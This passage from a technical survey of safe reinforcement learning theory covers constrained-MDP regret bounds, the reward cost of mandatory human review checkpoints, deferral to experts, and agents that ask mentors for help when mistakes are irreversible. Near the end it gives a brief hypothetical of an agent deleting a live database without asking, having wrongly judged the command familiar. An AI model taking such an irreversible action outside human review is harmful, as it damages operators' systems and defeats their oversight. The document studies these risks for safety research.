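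For the √K/ρ term, suppose the most rewarding action has an expected cost exactly at the limit of 0.5 in the first problem and 1/(8√K) above it in the second. With K = 10,000 episodes, the difference is 0.00125. Random variation in the average of 10,000 observations is about four times as large, so the agent cannot reliably tell the problems apart. To be safe in the second problem, it must sometimes choose an action with more slack. The largest slack is ρ = 0.03, so switching actions lowers the expected cost by at most 0.03 + 0.00125 = 0.03125, and the agent must switch at least 0.00125/0.03125 = 4% of the time. Each switch loses half a unit of reward. The agent must be just as cautious in the first problem, where it loses at least 200 units of reward unnecessarily over the 10,000 episodes. With a smaller ρ, it would have to switch more often and would lose more reward.

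For the 1/(dρ) term, suppose the baseline earns nothing and the two other actions each earn 1. One of them has a cost ρ below the limit and the other a cost 2ρ above it, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The argument has four steps:

- A policy that is safe whichever way round they are can give the two actions a total probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). With d = 0.005 and ρ = 0.03, this is 25%.
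- The costs of the two actions differ by 3ρ, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ρ² trials.
- The agent can make these trials in only a fraction of episodes, of order d/ρ, so it needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes.
- In most of these episodes it plays the baseline and loses a full unit of reward.

The difficulty in these constructions comes from having to learn the costs safely. The rewards are fixed, and even an agent that knew them all in advance would face the same lower bound.

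The two bounds grow at the same rate in K, d and ρ, but their constants may differ greatly. In the first construction, the proof guarantees a loss of hundreds where the formula gives thousands. Stradi and colleagues had earlier proved the √K/ρ part for all algorithms whose positive violation grows more slowly than √K. When violation may grow like √K, the regret bound of their algorithm does not depend on the margin ρ. The dependence on ρ therefore seems to come from demanding almost no violation rather than from having a constraint.

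### When only the final policy must be safe

Some designers can tolerate violations during training, for example in a test environment, and only need the policy they deploy to be safe. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count the episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best value. They distinguish two standards for the policy that the algorithm returns:

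| Standard | Expected cost of the returned policy | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | At most τ + ε | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict feasibility | At most τ | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) |

(They write ζ for the Slater margin ρ, and the table leaves out constants and logarithms.) The relaxed figure matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, so learning a constrained problem is no harder than learning an ordinary one if a small excess is tolerated. The strict figure is larger by a factor of (H/ρ)² and matches a lower bound that holds even for an agent with a simulator that can try any action in any state.

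The extra factor arises for the same reason as in learning from a simulator. For the strict standard, the algorithm plans with a limit slightly below τ. When the Slater margin is small, this tighter limit loses a lot of reward unless the cost estimates are very accurate. For the relaxed standard, the algorithm plans with a limit slightly above τ.

In the review example, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the factor is 1/0.03², or about 1,100. But this comparison makes the relaxed standard look better than it is, because the same ε applies to both reward and incidents. With ε = 0.1, a relaxed policy may cause 0.15 expected incidents, so even a policy that always acts directly would pass. To keep the excess below 0.005, the designer has to set ε to 0.005, which takes on the order of 80,000 episodes, compared with about 220,000 for strict feasibility with ε = 0.1. For rare harms, the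 practical difference can therefore be much smaller than the formulas imply.

Strict feasibility does not guarantee that policies used during training satisfy the constraint. The algorithm uses optimistic cost estimates, and the paper bounds only signed violation. The returned policy is also a random mixture of the training policies, some of which may exceed the cost limit.

### Who can supply a safe policy

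Every result with zero violation during learning depends on the known baseline. Stradi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a trading program, which can stop trading, but not for an aircraft in flight. Where doing nothing is unsafe, the baseline might be an established procedure with a long safety record.

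"Always ask for review" qualifies as a safe starting policy if reviewed work can be shown to stay below the limit with some slack. Suppose the limit is an incident probability of 0.05. An operator with records of 300 reviewed jobs and six incidents can be about 95% confident that the probability is below 0.04, which gives an initial margin of 0.01. With 3,000 jobs and 60 incidents, the bound falls to about 0.025 and the margin rises to 0.025. More records of existing practice can thus replace some of the agent's cautious exploration, but they must cover the same kind of work that the agent will submit. If reviewers miss more of the agent's mistakes than of their colleagues', the bound may be wrong, and the guarantee for every later episode depends on it.

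If the limit were 0.02, always submitting would leave no slack. The mixing rule would then give the baseline a weight of 1 whenever the candidate's estimated cost exceeded the limit, and the agent would never act directly.

The baseline must also satisfy all the limits at once. Suppose reviewers can handle only 70% of jobs, which adds a second limit of 0.7 expected reviews per episode. Always submitting breaks this second limit. The policy with the most slack under both limits acts directly about 31% of the time, and its slack is only 0.0056, less than a fifth of the previous margin. Nobody could identify this policy as safe without already knowing how often direct action causes incidents, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

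Without a known safe policy, zero violation is impossible in general. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and coauthors that establishes this even for simple bandits. Suppose one of two actions always causes an incident, the other never does, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Any policy chooses at least one of the actions with probability 0.5 or more. If that action is the harmful one, the chance of an incident in the first episode is at least 0.5, which exceeds a limit of 0.05.

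The next best guarantee is that total violation stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues gives an algorithm with this guarantee for signed violation. The agent must know that a policy with a given level of safety exists, but it need not know which policy that is. In episode k, the algorithm tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k.

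Stradi and colleagues achieve a similar result for positive violation with CV-OPS, which requires only that some policy has slack. Before pursuing any reward, CV-OPS looks for a safe baseline by running two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to reduce violation, and the other puts weight on whichever limit those policies violate most. Once the observed costs show enough slack, the agent switches to S-OPS, and its baseline is a random mixture of the policies it has already played.

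All the violation happens during this search, which lasts at most on the order of 1/ρ⁴ episodes. For ρ = 0.03, that is about 1.2 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. A learning algorithm with a slightly better regret guarantee would shorten the search to order 1/ρ², or about 1,100 episodes. By comparison, the operator in the review example could establish a usable baseline from the records of 300 reviewed jobs.

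## What a regret bound says about the cost of a checkpoint

The regret bounds in the last two sections compare a learning agent with the best policy that obeys the safety rule. That policy also gives up reward to obey the rule, so regret doesn't include this loss. An operator who wants to know how much reward is lost by requiring a checkpoint has to add this loss to the regret.

### The loss that never fades

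With V_gate for the best value behind the gate, the identity that splits an agent's total loss into price and regret becomes

K × V_max − Σ V(π_k) = K × (V_max − V_gate) + [ K × V_gate − Σ V(π_k) ]

The first term grows in proportion to K, and a regret bound restricts only the second.

In the review example, the price of mandatory review is 3 per episode. With the gate in place, the agent can only submit, so it has nothing to learn and its regret is zero. Over 10,000 episodes, it still earns 70,000 instead of 100,000.

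Regret can't be negative behind a gate, because no policy there can skip the review. An agent under a budget can exceed the limit, so its regret can be negative, as Efroni and colleagues noted, and may cancel the price term. For example, an agent that ignores the budget of 0.05 incidents and always acts directly has a price term of 18,750 over 10,000 episodes and a regret of −18,750. Its total loss is zero because it gave up nothing to stay within the limit, which it exceeded by 500 incidents in total.

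A rule can even reduce regret while lowering the total reward an agent can expect. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and must give each option a minimum share of the picks. A search engine might do this so that every advertiser gets some exposure. The paper measures regret against the best policy that respects the shares. Suppose there are two options, worth 0.9 and 0.6 on average, and the agent must pick the worse one at least 20% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds the rule lowers the expected total reward by 2,000 × 0.3 = 600, but the bound on regret is only about 1.3. Without the rule, the same formula gives about 247, because the agent would have to choose the worse option some of the time to learn that it is worse. With the rule,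 the compulsory picks already provide that information. So an agent's regret may be close to zero partly because the rule makes it give up a lot of reward.

### What a bound establishes

A process with a gate and fixed approval probabilities is an ordinary MDP, so the best results for ordinary MDPs apply to it directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order

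min{ √(SAH³K), HK }

with S states, A actions and H steps, leaving out logarithms. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. An agent can therefore learn to work well under a checkpoint even if it starts out knowing nothing about which proposals the reviewer approves. The bound also gives a rate, since regret per episode falls like 1/√K. If the agent must also stay within a limit on expected incidents while it learns, the bound depends on the margin as well.

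The formula gives a rough idea of how much harder the checkpoint makes learning. If a process has 100 states with two gated actions each, the gate adds 200 review states, tripling the number of states. If every action also takes two steps instead of one, H doubles, and the bound rises by a factor of √(3 × 2³), or about 4.9. The regret itself probably rises by less, since the agent has no choice to make in a review state.

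The formula does not include the price. Two gated processes with the same S, A, H and K have the same bound, even if review takes almost none of the reward in one and most of it in the other. Zhang and colleagues also prove a finer bound of order √(SAH²K × v), where v is the value of the best policy, here V_gate. If review takes more of the reward and V_gate falls from 20 to 5, the price rises by 15 per episode and this bound falls by half.

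A regret bound also cannot show whether the checkpoint is worth having, because that depends on harm the reward may leave out. In the review example, regret behind the gate is zero whether the harm per incident, h, is 10 units or 1,000. But the net price, 3 − 0.08h, is 2.2 in the first case and −77 in the second.

### Bounds larger than the total reward

Even as a statement about learning, a worst-case bound may be empty at realistic sizes. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, regret can never exceed HK, and dividing the bound by this maximum gives

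√(SAH³K) / HK = √(SAH / K)

The bound is therefore informative only when K is larger than SAH. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, SAH is 20,000:

| Episodes | √(SAH³K) | Largest possible reward | Bound as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89,000 | 20,000 | 447% |
| 10,000 | 283,000 | 200,000 | 141% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 10% |
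| 200,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 4,000,000,000 | 1% |

An operator who runs 1,000 episodes a day would need 20 days to complete the number in the third row, five and a half years for the fourth and almost 550 years for the last. If the agent must also end up with a policy strictly within a limit, and the Slater margin is 1, the formula of Liu and colleagues raises the fourth row's 2 million episodes to 800 million.

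These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The bound proved by Zhang and colleagues has the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. With a failure probability of 5%, natural logarithms and a constant of 1, the first expression in the bound drops below HK only after about 2.4 trillion episodes. Such a large factor probably comes from the method of proof rather than the algorithm's behavior.

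Zhang and colleagues had removed a much larger obstacle, a term in earlier bounds that does not grow with K but can be enormous. For UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017, this term is S²AH³, or 800 million in this example, so the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 41 million episodes, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

A better algorithm can't remove the threshold at SAH, because the lower bound has the same form. When K is below SAH, any learner has regret of at least a fixed fraction of HK on some problem of this size. But the worst problem of a given size may be very different from the operator's.

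*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compares several theoretical bounds with the number of steps that two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to find an optimal policy in 155 tasks from Atari games and other standard benchmarks. To calculate the bounds exactly, the researchers shortened some of the tasks and listed every state, up to tens of millions in the largest tasks. For PPO, the worst-case bound was typically off by a factor of 72 billion. A bound equal to states × actions × steps was typically within a factor of 20, but it barely predicted which tasks were harder, with a rank correlation of 0.26. The number of steps DQN needed predicted PPO's far better, with a correlation of 0.77.

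The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.81, was a new measure called the effective horizon. This is roughly how many steps an agent must plan ahead if it estimates the value of later steps by acting at random. One step was enough in about two thirds of the tasks, which helps explain why the worst-case bound predicted so poorly. These bounds concern the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy, not regret, and the tasks had no randomness or safety limits. Still, the results suggest that an operator would learn more about how much training is needed from a trial run with another algorithm than from most of the bounds.

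### Free to skip the human or required to consult

Several algorithms learn when to involve a person, and their regret bounds may look like bounds on the cost of oversight. Whether they are depends on the benchmark. Suppose an agent in the review example submits every job for 10,000 episodes:

| Benchmark | Value per episode | Regret of always submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that may skip review | 10 | 30,000 |
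| Best policy within the budget of 0.05 | 8.125 | 11,250 |
| Best policy that must submit | 7 | 0 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. The reward it loses to the safety constraint counts entirely as regret under the first benchmark and not at all under the last.

*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) uses a benchmark of the first kind. Its algorithm, UCRL2-MC, decides at each step whether a human or a machine should act. It does not control what either then does, and it assumes that their policies stay fixed. The total cost consists of the cost of what happens in the environment, a cost for using each controller, and a cost for every handover. The last two let the designer limit how much a person has to do and how often they are interrupted.

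UCRL2-MC models each step in two layers. First, the chosen controller takes an action, with probabilities that depend on how it tends to act. Then the action leads to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the environment. The algorithm keeps separate confidence intervals for the two layers and plans optimistically by dynamic programming. Over T steps, its regret against the best switching policy is of order √T.

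For a single team, the separation makes the regret bound slightly worse than a standard algorithm's, but it helps when many teams work in the same environment. What the algorithm learns about the roads from one driver also applies to the next, so it only has to learn the new driver's habits. In simulations with ten teams, UCRL2-MC had much less regret than the standard algorithm.

The simulated task was to steer a car past obstacles on a three-lane road. The machine had trained on roads without traffic, where it was nearly perfect, but the human was more reliable in heavy traffic. UCRL2-MC learned to hand control to the human when traffic built up. Over 20,000 episodes, its regret grew more slowly than the number of steps, whereas the regret of a human or a machine driving alone grew in proportion to the number of steps.

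The slope of the human's linear regret is the difference in cost per episode between driving alone and the best switching policy, which is the extra cost of requiring a human to always drive. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues attribute the linear growth to a lack of exploration, but exploration would not help a human who has to drive the whole way. The regret of UCRL2-MC does not include this extra cost, because neither the algorithm nor its benchmark has to follow that rule.

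Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, consider a language model that answers queries and can pass any of them to a human expert. The best policy defers when the model's probability of being right falls below

1 − (cost of deferring) / (cost of a wrong answer)

The cost of deferring includes the delay it causes for later queries. If the expert's time costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10, then with nobody waiting, the model should defer when its chance of being right is below 0.9. If deferring would also add 1 in delays to later queries, that threshold drops to 0.8. The benchmark is computed from the model's true accuracy at each level of confidence, which the learner has to estimate from the expert's answers.

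With n confidence levels and T queries, regret is at most of order √(nT), up to logarithms. If every accuracy is either exactly at the threshold or a fixed distance from it, regret is of order n log T. Saketos and colleagues state that regret here measures only the extra cost of learning these accuracies. It excludes the experts' fees and the waiting that the best policy also incurs, as well as any loss from sorting answers into a few confidence levels, since the benchmark uses the same levels.

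The learner observes whether an answer was right only if it defers the query. It therefore starts by assuming that the model is unreliable, and defers more often than the benchmark would. Under mandatory review, an expert would check every answer, so the operator would get this information without extra deferrals. As with the compulsory picks, mandatory review leaves less to learn but can still cost more than letting the learner choose when to defer.

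If an operator is free to decide when a human review is worthwhile, regret should be measured against a benchmark policy that may skip review. When a law or contract requires review, the operator can't use that policy, and regret against it combines a cost the agent can reduce by learning with one it can't. One could restrict UCRL2-MC to switching policies that give a human control before certain actions. The requirement would then add the difference in cost between the best restricted policy and the best unrestricted one.

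### Estimating the price

The direct way to measure how much a checkpoint reduces the achievable value is to find the best policy with and without it, then subtract the two values. The subtraction magnifies relative errors. If the true values are 10 and 7 and the estimates are off by 5% in opposite directions, the estimated difference is 3.85 or 2.15 instead of 3.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an agent can learn a good policy in each process. If both policies are within ε of optimal and the operator measures their values accurately, the estimated price is off by at most ε. Learning theory guarantees that SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for each process, up to constants and logarithms. For the process in the table above and an error of 0.2, that is 200 million episodes.

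In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) study a machine that advises a human, who may ignore the advice. They subtract a penalty β from the reward for each piece of advice, so that the machine gives advice only when it matters. Their algorithm first explores without regard to reward, then uses the data it collects to compute a nearly optimal policy for any β. A neutral check with a fixed fee reduces the reward in the same way, so an operator could use this method to plot the reward lost to such a check against its fee without collecting new data for each fee.

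Simulation lets an operator compare regimes that would be too dangerous to try. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, simulated a project under permanent human direction, under permanent AI control and under a policy that learned when to switch. They assumed that incidents cluster, with one error making others more likely for a while. Human direction gave the best final quality and the least volatility but cost the most to run. The learned policy scored higher overall than either fixed regime and came close to an approximate benchmark with full information. Its lead over permanent human direction estimates the price of requiring a human throughout. The estimate is probably slightly low because the learned policy is not quite optimal.

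Such an estimate depends on how realistic the simulation is. Yan and colleagues checked the clustering against records of real AI agents. In one test, on 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, a model that used the history of incidents predicted new ones better than one that did not. But they assumed that human checking weakens the chain of errors, and much of the value of supervision in the simulation depends on that assumption.

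A randomised comparison needs no model at all. The operator sends some episodes through the gate at random, lets the others go without it, and compares average rewards. If both agents are still learning, with regrets R_gate and R_free against the best policies in their own processes, then after K episodes each the expected difference is

price + (R_gate − R_free) / K

Bounds on the two regrets therefore limit how far learning can distort the result. With trained agents the last term is small.

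The number of episodes needed to estimate the price depends on how much rewards vary, not on the number of states. If rewards in the review example have a standard deviation of 5, about 2,100 episodes in each group are enough to estimate the price of 3 to within 0.3, with 95% confidence. But the group without the checkpoint would have about 210 incidents, compared with 42 in the other group, which may be unacceptable if the checkpoint exists to prevent serious harm.

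Episodes that share a resource can bias the comparison. Suppose jobs arrive at random at an average of ten an hour, and one reviewer can handle twelve. If the experiment sends half of the jobs to review, a standard queueing formula gives an average of under nine minutes per review, including the wait. If every job went to review, the average would be 30 minutes, so the experiment would greatly underestimate the delay a mandatory checkpoint causes.

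*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how large such a bias can be. In its simplest example, customers arrive to rent a single home, and a change to the website makes each slightly more likely to book. Customers who see the change book more often, but their bookings leave the home occupied for later customers. If the home is occupied half the time, the simple comparison gives twice the true effect. The paper's correction compares the long-run consequences of each choice instead of its immediate reward. The remaining bias is very small if the change barely affects the transition probabilities. A mandatory gate redirects every action it covers, so the correction may not work as well there. Assigning whole teams, each with its own reviewers, to one regime or the other would avoid most of the problem.

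The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of reviewing breast scans. Scans from 105,915 women were read either by two radiologists, the standard procedure, or with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and that the AI group's reading workload was 44% lower. Requiring a second reading of every scan therefore seems to take more work than this alternative without finding more cancers. But the AI also helped the radiologists interpret the scans, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the second reading.

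The trial also shows how large a sample is needed to measure a rare outcome. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. An operator measuring a checkpoint's effect on incidents that happen a few times per thousand jobs should expect to need a sample of similar size.

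## Irreversible mistakes and asking a person for help

The regret bounds so far assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that causes an incident in one episode starts the next from the same state, with as much reward still to earn. This assumption is more reasonable for a misdelivered parcel than for a deleted database or a dead patient. Without it, no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time unless it has something else to rely on. In several papers, the agent can ask a person for help.

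### Resets and reachable states

Resetting the agent after every episode is the simplest way to make mistakes recoverable. Results for continuous runs assume instead that the agent can always return to earlier states. This assumption fails in an example from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), where a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach and cannot get it back. In that paper the robot can call a person to reset the scene, which takes the person's time but makes the mistake recoverable again. Calling a person would not help with a mistake that no one can reverse, such as a fatal injury.

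Some papers assume recoverability less obviously, by comparing the agent with the best policy from whatever state it has already reached when they define regret. Under this definition, a robot that drives off a pier and sinks has no further regret, because no policy could then earn any reward. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it forces regret against the best policy from the start to grow in proportion to time, and notes that an agent can enter traps and still have sublinear regret when the comparison begins from its current state. Algorithms that achieve such sublinear bounds for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

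### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single choice. The agent must pick one of two actions without knowing which leads to Heaven, where the reward is high forever, and which leads to Hell, where it is low forever.

Suppose each step earns a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent picks the first action with probability p. Over T steps, it loses an average reward of (1 − p)(T − 1) if the first action leads to Heaven and p(T − 1) if it leads to Hell. These losses sum to T − 1, so at least one is (T − 1)/2 or more. In that case, average regret per step stays at least about one half however long the run lasts, because the agent learns where its action leads only after it can no longer change its choice. With a reset every 50 steps, the agent could try one action, see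 the result and lose at most 49 in total.

A safe policy known in advance can supply the missing information, but the zero-violation results that use one still assume the agent is reset after each episode. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) gives the agent no mentor but lets it abstain from acting. Cautious learning then achieves sublinear regret if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, sublinear regret is impossible because the agent cannot safely learn when acting is beneficial.

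### The chance of surviving the whole run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first consider safety alone. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, whose action it then takes. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

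μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

A small risk at every step lowers the product of payoffs far more than it lowers the sum. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps. Measured by the sum of payoffs, the agent's regret is 100, or √T, which would count as a good result in the earlier sections. But its chance of surviving is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^(−44). To survive with 99% probability, it would need a risk of about one in a million per step. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as T grows. They also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually needs less help.

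The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to inputs it has not asked about. For this the paper assumes local generalisation: if the agent uses the mentor's action for input x' at a different input x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's own action for x by at most

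L × distance(x, x')

for some fixed number L.

### When rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that asking rarely can be disastrous, even with local generalisation. For any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1. The mentor can then be perfectly safe while the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

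The proof splits the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the agent learns nothing about the next section from an answer in this one.

With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1/20,000 in the middle of a section and 1/40,000 on average. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of surviving is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or one in 77,000.

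With a million sections, each error would be a hundred times less dangerous, and the agent would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The construction therefore needs far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps.

### Mentors with learnable policies

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern. The paper's positive result instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies, and it holds under either of two sets of conditions.

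Under one, the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules "submit every payment above some amount" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule submits the smaller of two payments and not the larger. The inputs must also be spread out enough that no set of them is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

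The alternative lets an adversary choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. The payment rules don't meet this requirement if amounts can be any number in a range, because an adversary can keep choosing payments closer to the unknown threshold.

The algorithm uses a standard learning method called Hedge, which keeps a weight on each candidate policy. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of policies that disagreed with the answer. Before taking the action that Hedge proposes, the agent also checks how far the current input is from the nearest one at which it has seen the mentor take that action. If the distance is too large, it asks the mentor.

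Hedge limits the number of wrong actions and the distance rule limits the harm from each, so the total harm is at most the product of the two limits. For inputs with n dimensions, regret over T steps is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and factors such as L. With one dimension and a million steps, the regret term is 0.01 and the question term is 100,000.

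The agent sets its distance threshold based on the planned length of the run and acts more cautiously in longer runs. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the agent's chance may be 5% plus the regret.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still collect very little reward. The 2025 paper extends the approach to MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent must also collect reward. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. Both start in the same state, and each then follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

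Plaut and colleagues build the result from three reductions, each of which uses a solution to an easier problem to solve a harder one:

1. Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer at every step. Because the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, the algorithm makes few errors, of order log T at most. Now let it ask at only about k random steps and learn from those. Its errors increase to roughly T/k.
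2. Make the agent also ask whenever the nearest relevant state is more than ε away. Each remaining error then adds at most Lε to the risk, or Lε × T/k in total. The additional questions number about 1/ε^n, because it takes about that many regions of width ε to fill an n-dimensional space.
3. Use the same algorithm, unchanged, to collect reward. An error changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly, but being in the wrong state can cost up to one unit of reward at every later step. Regret is therefore at most about T times the total risk from step 2.

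The proof of the third step uses the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits. Adding and subtracting this quantity splits regret into a loss from being in worse states and a loss from choosing worse actions in the states visited. The first loss includes the effect of irreversible damage.

The paper chooses ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of errors is then about T^(1/(2n+2)) and the total risk about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives

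regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

and the number of questions has the same order. Both grow more slowly than T, which makes this the first such guarantee for irreversible MDPs with infinitely many states.

### The effect of dimension

Average regret per step falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is T^(−1/4) for one dimension and T^(−1/22) for ten. Without constants and logarithms, that gives:

| Steps in the run | Average regret, n = 1 | Average regret, n = 10 |
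|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.032 | 0.53 |
| One billion | 0.0056 | 0.39 |
| One trillion | 0.001 | 0.28 |

Halving the average takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4.2 million times as many in ten. To reduce it to 0.1, the agent needs 10,000 steps in one dimension and 10^22 in ten, which would take over 300 million years at a million steps per second.

The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls at the same rate, so with ten dimensions the formula allows questions on more than half the steps in a million-step run. The bound on questions also includes the largest distance between the states the agent meets, raised to the power n, the number of dimensions. Doubling that distance in ten dimensions multiplies this term by 1,024.

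Learning seems to be this slow because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, not because mistakes are irreversible. The agent also has to do this when every mistake is recoverable, and Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for such problems in 2012. A record of the mentor's past decisions could supply many of the examples before the run begins, which Plaut and colleagues suggest as a way to improve the bounds.

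### What counts as similar

The guarantee depends heavily on local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The spots probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the scans would have to treat the two spots as very different despite their similar sizes.

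This makes the assumption easier to satisfy in principle, but the agent must then measure distance in a way that reflects danger. It doesn't need to know L or the full state description, but it does need the exact distance to the nearest relevant example. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

Suppose an agent has seen its mentor delete a test database. The command to delete the live database might differ by only one word. If the agent measures the distance between commands by their text, it will treat the new command as familiar and run it without asking. Since the agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, it could not learn from its data beforehand that its measure of distance was wrong.

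Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, the mentor's action might be perfectly safe at every input while any other action is certain to cause a catastrophe, so the agent would have to match the mentor every time. The 2024 paper proves that the agent cannot do this if it asks only a few questions, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the inputs are well spread out.

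### The mentor as the benchmark

The mentor in these papers need not be optimal, and regret measures only how far the agent falls short of the mentor. It excludes any loss from the mentor being worse than the best policy, just as it excludes the price of a constraint. In the review example, an agent that copies a mentor who submits every job has no regret, although it earns 1.125 less per job than the best policy within the limit.

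The mentor's time doesn't count towards regret either. Plaut and colleagues keep the number of questions as a separate objective, because it is unclear how much reward one question should be worth. An operator who knows how much reward to deduct per question can add the total deduction to the regret, but the theorem doesn't give the best balance between the two.

### An advisor who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can do better than its human advisor. At each step, the agent either acts directly or delegates to the advisor. The advisor may make many small mistakes, but must never take an action that irreversibly destroys long-term value, and must have some minimum probability of taking an optimal action in every state.

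The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

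In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to ask the advisor one question. The agent has two hypotheses, and under each the advisor takes only the action that leads to Heaven. Seeing the advisor's action lets the agent rule out one of the hypotheses.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, with rewards discounted by γ. The effective length of the run is T = 1/(1 − γ). Regret is of order T^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). If T is 100 million steps, regret is of order one million and the number of delegations is of order 100, ignoring constant factors.

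The constants can be enormous, because the bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. If there are ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who picks an optimal action at least 10% of the time, the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 46 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the threshold is about 92 trillion steps. These figures assume the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and ignore a further factor for the loss from ordinary errors.

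An earlier version of the theory drew objections on the AI Alignment Forum. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) conceded that people could not realistically meet the requirement on the advisor. The requirement also made the model unsuitable for studying AI that prevents catastrophes, since the advisor must already be able to avoid all of them. Kosoy planned to relax the requirement in later work.

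In the comments, Michael Cohen pointed to a proof step that discards states the agent cannot reach from the start. Cohen argued that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always return to a state it has left. The objection seems mistaken, because the step keeps every state the agent can reach from the start, including Heaven and Hell, which the agent cannot leave.

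Cohen also questioned the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes. That objection is right, since other bounds cover continuous runs in which every state remains reachable. Kosoy's 2019 paper states more accurately that most earlier results either use episodes or assume there are no traps.

### Trial runs, thresholds and several mentors

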